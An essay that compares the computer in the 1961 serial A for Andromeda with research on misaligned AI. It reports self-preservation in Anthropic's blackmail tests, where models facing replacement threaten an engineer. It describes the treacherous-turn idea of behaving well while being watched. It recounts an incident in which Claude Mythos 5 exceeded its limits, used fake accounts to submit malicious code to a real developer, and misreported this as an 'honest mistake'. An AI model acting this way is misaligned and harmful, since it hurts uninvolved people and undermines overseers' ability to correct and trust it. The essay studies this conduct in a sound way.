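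People also feel sorry for her. At the 2006 screening covered by The Medium Is Not Enough, Peter Halliday, who played Fleming, recalled that an angry man had grabbed him in a pub and demanded to know how he could do such horrible things to "that beautiful woman". The man had presumably watched a story in which Fleming is right about the danger, yet he sided with the machine's agent. This is one actor's memory, 45 years later, but it suggests that the disguise worked well on viewers too.

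Much of this is Elliot's doing. The androgynous figure that Hoyle imagined could have talked to ministers just as well, but might not have made viewers so protective. The director, Michael Hayes, also told Julie Christie to play the part more impassively than she wanted to. Andromeda therefore does little to charm anyone, and her appeal comes mostly from her looks. In the plot, the computer copied Christine because she was the person it had been able to control and scan, and nothing suggests that it chose her looks for their effect.

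Recent experiments suggest that a machine can persuade people without a body. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics by text with AI models. They tested 19 models on 707 issues and measured how far people's opinions moved. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

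None of these models had a face. If their results carry over to Thorness, the computer could have won many of its arguments by printing out plenty of relevant information, which it could already do. But the people in the experiment had agreed to a conversation, whereas a minister can ignore a printout. Andromeda's body may therefore help the computer more in getting people's attention than in changing their minds.

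### An agent controlled by pain

The computer can give Andromeda orders through the terminals, and it hurts her when she disobeys. She still becomes more human as the story goes on, with Fleming's encouragement. According to Tropedia, he teaches her the difference between "nasty" and "nice" by pinching her and then caressing her. Later he kisses her. The physicist Fred Taylor, who saw the serial as a teenager, remembered the kiss fondly in *A glimpse of my own future, and a girl to boot* (2006), and wrote that Fleming did it for scientific purposes, to show her that she had emotions. We Are Cult says that he forces it on her. The Sci Fi Freak Site's reviewer thinks he doesn't care about her even while he is kissing her, and only wants a way to beat the computer.

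If that reviewer is right, Fleming's attention to Andromeda fails the same test as the computer's gifts, because she might well reject it if she knew its purpose. Fleming and the computer are both trying to use her, though only the computer burns her hands.

Pain keeps her obedient for a surprisingly long time. After Fleming has wrecked the computer, she tells him that she hated it. When he asks why she did not help him sooner, she replies that logic is stronger than emotion, and that people also carry on as their situation requires even when they hate it. Her hatred had made her an unreliable agent for the computer, but she acts on it fully only when the machine can no longer punish her.

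After the computer is destroyed with an axe, Andromeda gets into the secure vault at Thorness, where the government has kept its only copy of the message, and burns the plans. Fleming and Adamson do not have the key to the vault. Burning the plans matters as much as destroying the computer because it stops Britain from building another one, though Intel still has its own copy. In Turchin's summary of the story, Andromeda dies when the computer is destroyed, which leaves out the burning of the plans.

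## How the computer deceives and attacks its opponents

After the interceptor works, the government has strong reasons to keep the computer running. Fleming is the main person trying to destroy it, so officials revoke his access. He can then interfere with the machine only through someone who still works with it.

That person is Dawnay, who has begun to doubt Andromeda, according to Headhunters Holosuite's *The Face of the Tiger*, a fan wiki's summary of the sixth episode. She agrees to enter a program that will convince the computer that Andromeda is dead. Presumably the two scientists hope to cut the machine off from its representative, since it would stop giving orders to someone it believed dead. But Andromeda communicates with the computer directly, so the lie can last only until she next does so. She discovers the program and reverses it.

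The computer then corrupts the formula for the healing enzyme, and Dawnay and her assistants fall gravely ill. Dawnay is close to death as the last episode begins. Andromeda tells Fleming that he can use the computer to find an antidote, according to TheTVDB's *The Last Mystery* (2006). Headhunters Holosuite says only that Fleming works out the correct formula and saves her. If both accounts are right, Fleming needs the computer's help to cure the illness it caused.

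Other accounts differ on whom the computer meant to harm. In the web synopsis *A for Andromeda*, the computer and Andromeda make a harmful enzyme to kill Fleming, but it misses him and kills some of the laboratory staff. Vineyard describes a flesh-eating bacterium, which the computer uses on Dawnay because she has questioned it. The sixth episode survives almost complete, so a summary of it is probably the best guide to what viewers saw. The web synopsis displays covers of the novelisation and may follow the book. If the weapon was meant for Fleming and hit other people by mistake, the attack is not evidence of the computer's attitude to Dawnay.

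Andromeda makes the next attempt herself, but fails to kill Fleming. The web synopsis says that the method was electrocution, which is also how Christine died. Andromeda then confesses to Fleming that she is the computer's slave and that it is working to take over humanity. His colleagues now agree with him, but the military controls the project and will not stop it. Fleming gets into the computer room (by deception, according to the web synopsis) and destroys the machine with an axe.

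### Revenge or the removal of an obstacle?

The corrupted formula looks like revenge, which would require the computer to have something like resentment over a past wrong. But the computer might also have attacked Dawnay because she was in its way, and for that it would need only a goal and the ability to recognise who threatened it.

The timing of the attack on Dawnay suggests revenge. Andromeda has already reversed the false program when the computer strikes, so hurting Dawnay repairs nothing. The assistants who fall ill with her had no known part in the sabotage. Tropedia describes the computer responding to Fleming's sabotage with increasingly hostile acts, and Marcus says that it became dangerous when Fleming interfered, "which it would not tolerate". The attack also backfires by helping to unite the scientists against the machine. A purely calculating computer could have restored its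 program and carried on being useful.

Dawnay is still dangerous to the computer after her program fails. She has access that Fleming has lost, she has just used it on his behalf, and she could try again. The computer has also already killed Christine and Cyclops, who had done nothing to it. We Are Cult likewise says the later violence happens because Fleming upsets the machine's plans and it wants him out of the way.

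The computer punishes Andromeda by burning her hands, then provides the salve that heals her. Providing the salve makes more sense if the computer wants an obedient agent in working order than if it wants revenge. Punishment can serve a goal by changing what people do next. The attack on Dawnay could also have been a warning to others against feeding the computer false information. If so, it could still serve a purpose even though the false program had already failed.

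The plot therefore makes sense without the computer resenting anyone. The simpler explanation is that it removes or frightens people who threaten its plans. The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost any evidence, since any opponent the computer attacks can be called an obstacle and any it spares can be called useful. Evidence for resentment would have to be an attack that harmed the computer's own interests and could not have improved its position. The illness of the assistants comes closest, but they shared a laboratory with Dawnay, and a harmful enzyme would affect them all.

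The sequel's claim that the first computer was brutal on purpose would add another motive, but nothing in the first serial requires it.

### How much the computer lies

The corrupted formula is the clearest case of deception by the computer. Dawnay's group falsely believe they are working with a healing substance, and the computer benefits from their mistake. Because its earlier formula was good, the computer does not have to persuade Dawnay to use this one, as a stranger with an unknown enzyme would.

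The computer's silence about its purpose is harder to classify. It lets ministers go on thinking that it is a British asset, but they formed that belief themselves, and the surviving accounts do not record the computer telling them so. Silence can still deceive when the silent party knows that the other is mistaken and depends on the mistake. By the time of the interceptor, the computer probably knows enough about the government to be deceiving it in this way.

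Andromeda is open with Fleming. She threatens him to his face, and in the novelisation she tells him the plan. Nicoll asks why she shouldn't be frank, given that the computer is much cleverer than its builders and thinks it has planned for every contingency. A lie would also gain little, because Fleming already believes the worst, and officials who have ignored all his warnings are unlikely to believe his account of a private conversation.

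The people at Thorness lie as well. If deception means planting a false belief that serves the deceiver's aim, Dawnay's program is a plain example, and in the broadcast it comes before the corrupted formula. Fleming's route into the computer room may be another. Most viewers would excuse both, because the scientists are defending themselves against a machine that has killed someone. But the order of events makes it hard to say that the machine introduced lying.

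### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how an AI system could pass every test of its conduct and still be dangerous. If its goals conflicted with people's, it would behave well while it was weak, because it would understand that people might otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it was strong enough to succeed, it would attack without warning or provocation. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A period of good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of good intentions, since a hostile system waiting to attack would behave like a friendly one.

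The computer at Thorness fits parts of this description:

| Condition | What happens in the story | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's goal conflicts with human interests | In the novelisation, the plan is to replace humans | Yes, unless the sequel's explanation is accepted |
| It cooperates while weak | It supplies the interceptor and the enzyme, but it has already killed Christine | Partly |
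| It cooperates in order to win time or trust | Its gifts have this effect, though nobody sees its reasoning | Probably |
| It attacks without warning or provocation | Andromeda threatens Fleming openly, and the corrupted formula follows sabotage | No |
| It waits until people cannot stop it | One man destroys it with an axe | No |

The computer's timing is only partly defensible. By the sixth episode the army protects it and the government will not give it up, so it may have judged that it was strong enough. If so, it mistook political strength for physical safety. But a machine following Bostrom's strategy would not have killed Christine early in the project, and would have had no reason to let Andromeda discuss its plans. The review under Karpathy's name criticized the killing on much the same grounds.

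This difference changes the builders' problem. Bostrom worried about people who have no evidence of danger because the system has given them none. Fleming's colleagues have a death, an open threat and a laboratory full of sick scientists, so better tests of the computer's conduct would add little to what they know.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Researchers now run such tests on real AI models. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer. Even when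 the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, the model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Cooper mentions this test, in the same article that discusses Hoyle's serial, to show that an alien AI blackmailing its guards would not be so far-fetched.

The following month Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so 80 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four.

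The blackmail is more like Andromeda's threat to Fleming than like the corrupted enzyme. The model does not have to lie to the engineer, because both the affair and the threat to reveal it are real within the scenario. Like the computer, the model treats a person as an obstacle, and we need not assume it dislikes him.

A sceptic can object that the model was only completing a story. The emails contain a secret, a deadline and a culprit, and a reader of thrillers would know what comes next. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and may well include *A for Andromeda*. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) argued that a chatbot which seems to want to survive may be playing a character based on such stories. If so, the test measures how well the model knows them.

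They also replied, in part, that a system playing a dangerous character can do real damage if it can send emails or run programs. Lynch and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the model was only playing a character. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. A model merely playing along with an obvious fiction should have chosen blackmail more often when it said it was being tested. But what a model writes about its beliefs may also be part of the performance, so this comparison cannot settle whether it was playing along.

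### A real software maintainer

A later, real incident occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In a challenge called capture the flag, the models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such action in 9 of its 43 runs.

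XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there without properly checking that it was connected to the target. The project's developer had nothing to do with the test. The model created an account through services that hid where it was connecting from, submitted malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. When an outsider warned that the code was harmful, the model used a fake account to make it look safe. It called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change, and the run ended only when the model reached its limit on text.

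This matches the corrupted enzyme much more closely than the blackmail test does. In both cases a machine offers something harmful as a useful contribution and relies on a person to use it. The institute's explanation also resembles the reading in which the computer acts only to achieve its goal. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, and the institute wrote that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The maintainer had done nothing to Mythos 5, which was only trying to get its code into the project and then met with refusals.

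The computer at Thorness pursues a purpose that its builders do not know, while Mythos 5 was trying to finish the job its testers had given it. In some runs, the testers' instructions mistakenly banned use of the network it needed for the solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of 10 such runs. The mistake doesn't excuse the model, because it also took unauthorised action in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

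A version of the role-play objection applies here too, since Mythos 5 may have thought that the developer was part of the exercise. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were not real, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

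Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This is reasonable, because a model that can persuade itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous whether or not it is sincere. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. These findings do not show where the behaviour came from. Stories may have contributed to it, but the cause does not change the problem for a maintainer who receives malicious code.

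### Better conduct or better test-spotting

Anthropic and AISI used different methods to examine the conduct behind the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved this way far less.

Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the models' caution, but AISI said it could not rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. A system that behaved well for that reason would meet one of the conditions of Bostrom's treacherous turn, even if it had no hostile plan.

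Anthropic has tried to measure how often this recognition matters. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, noticing a test changes the model's behaviour.
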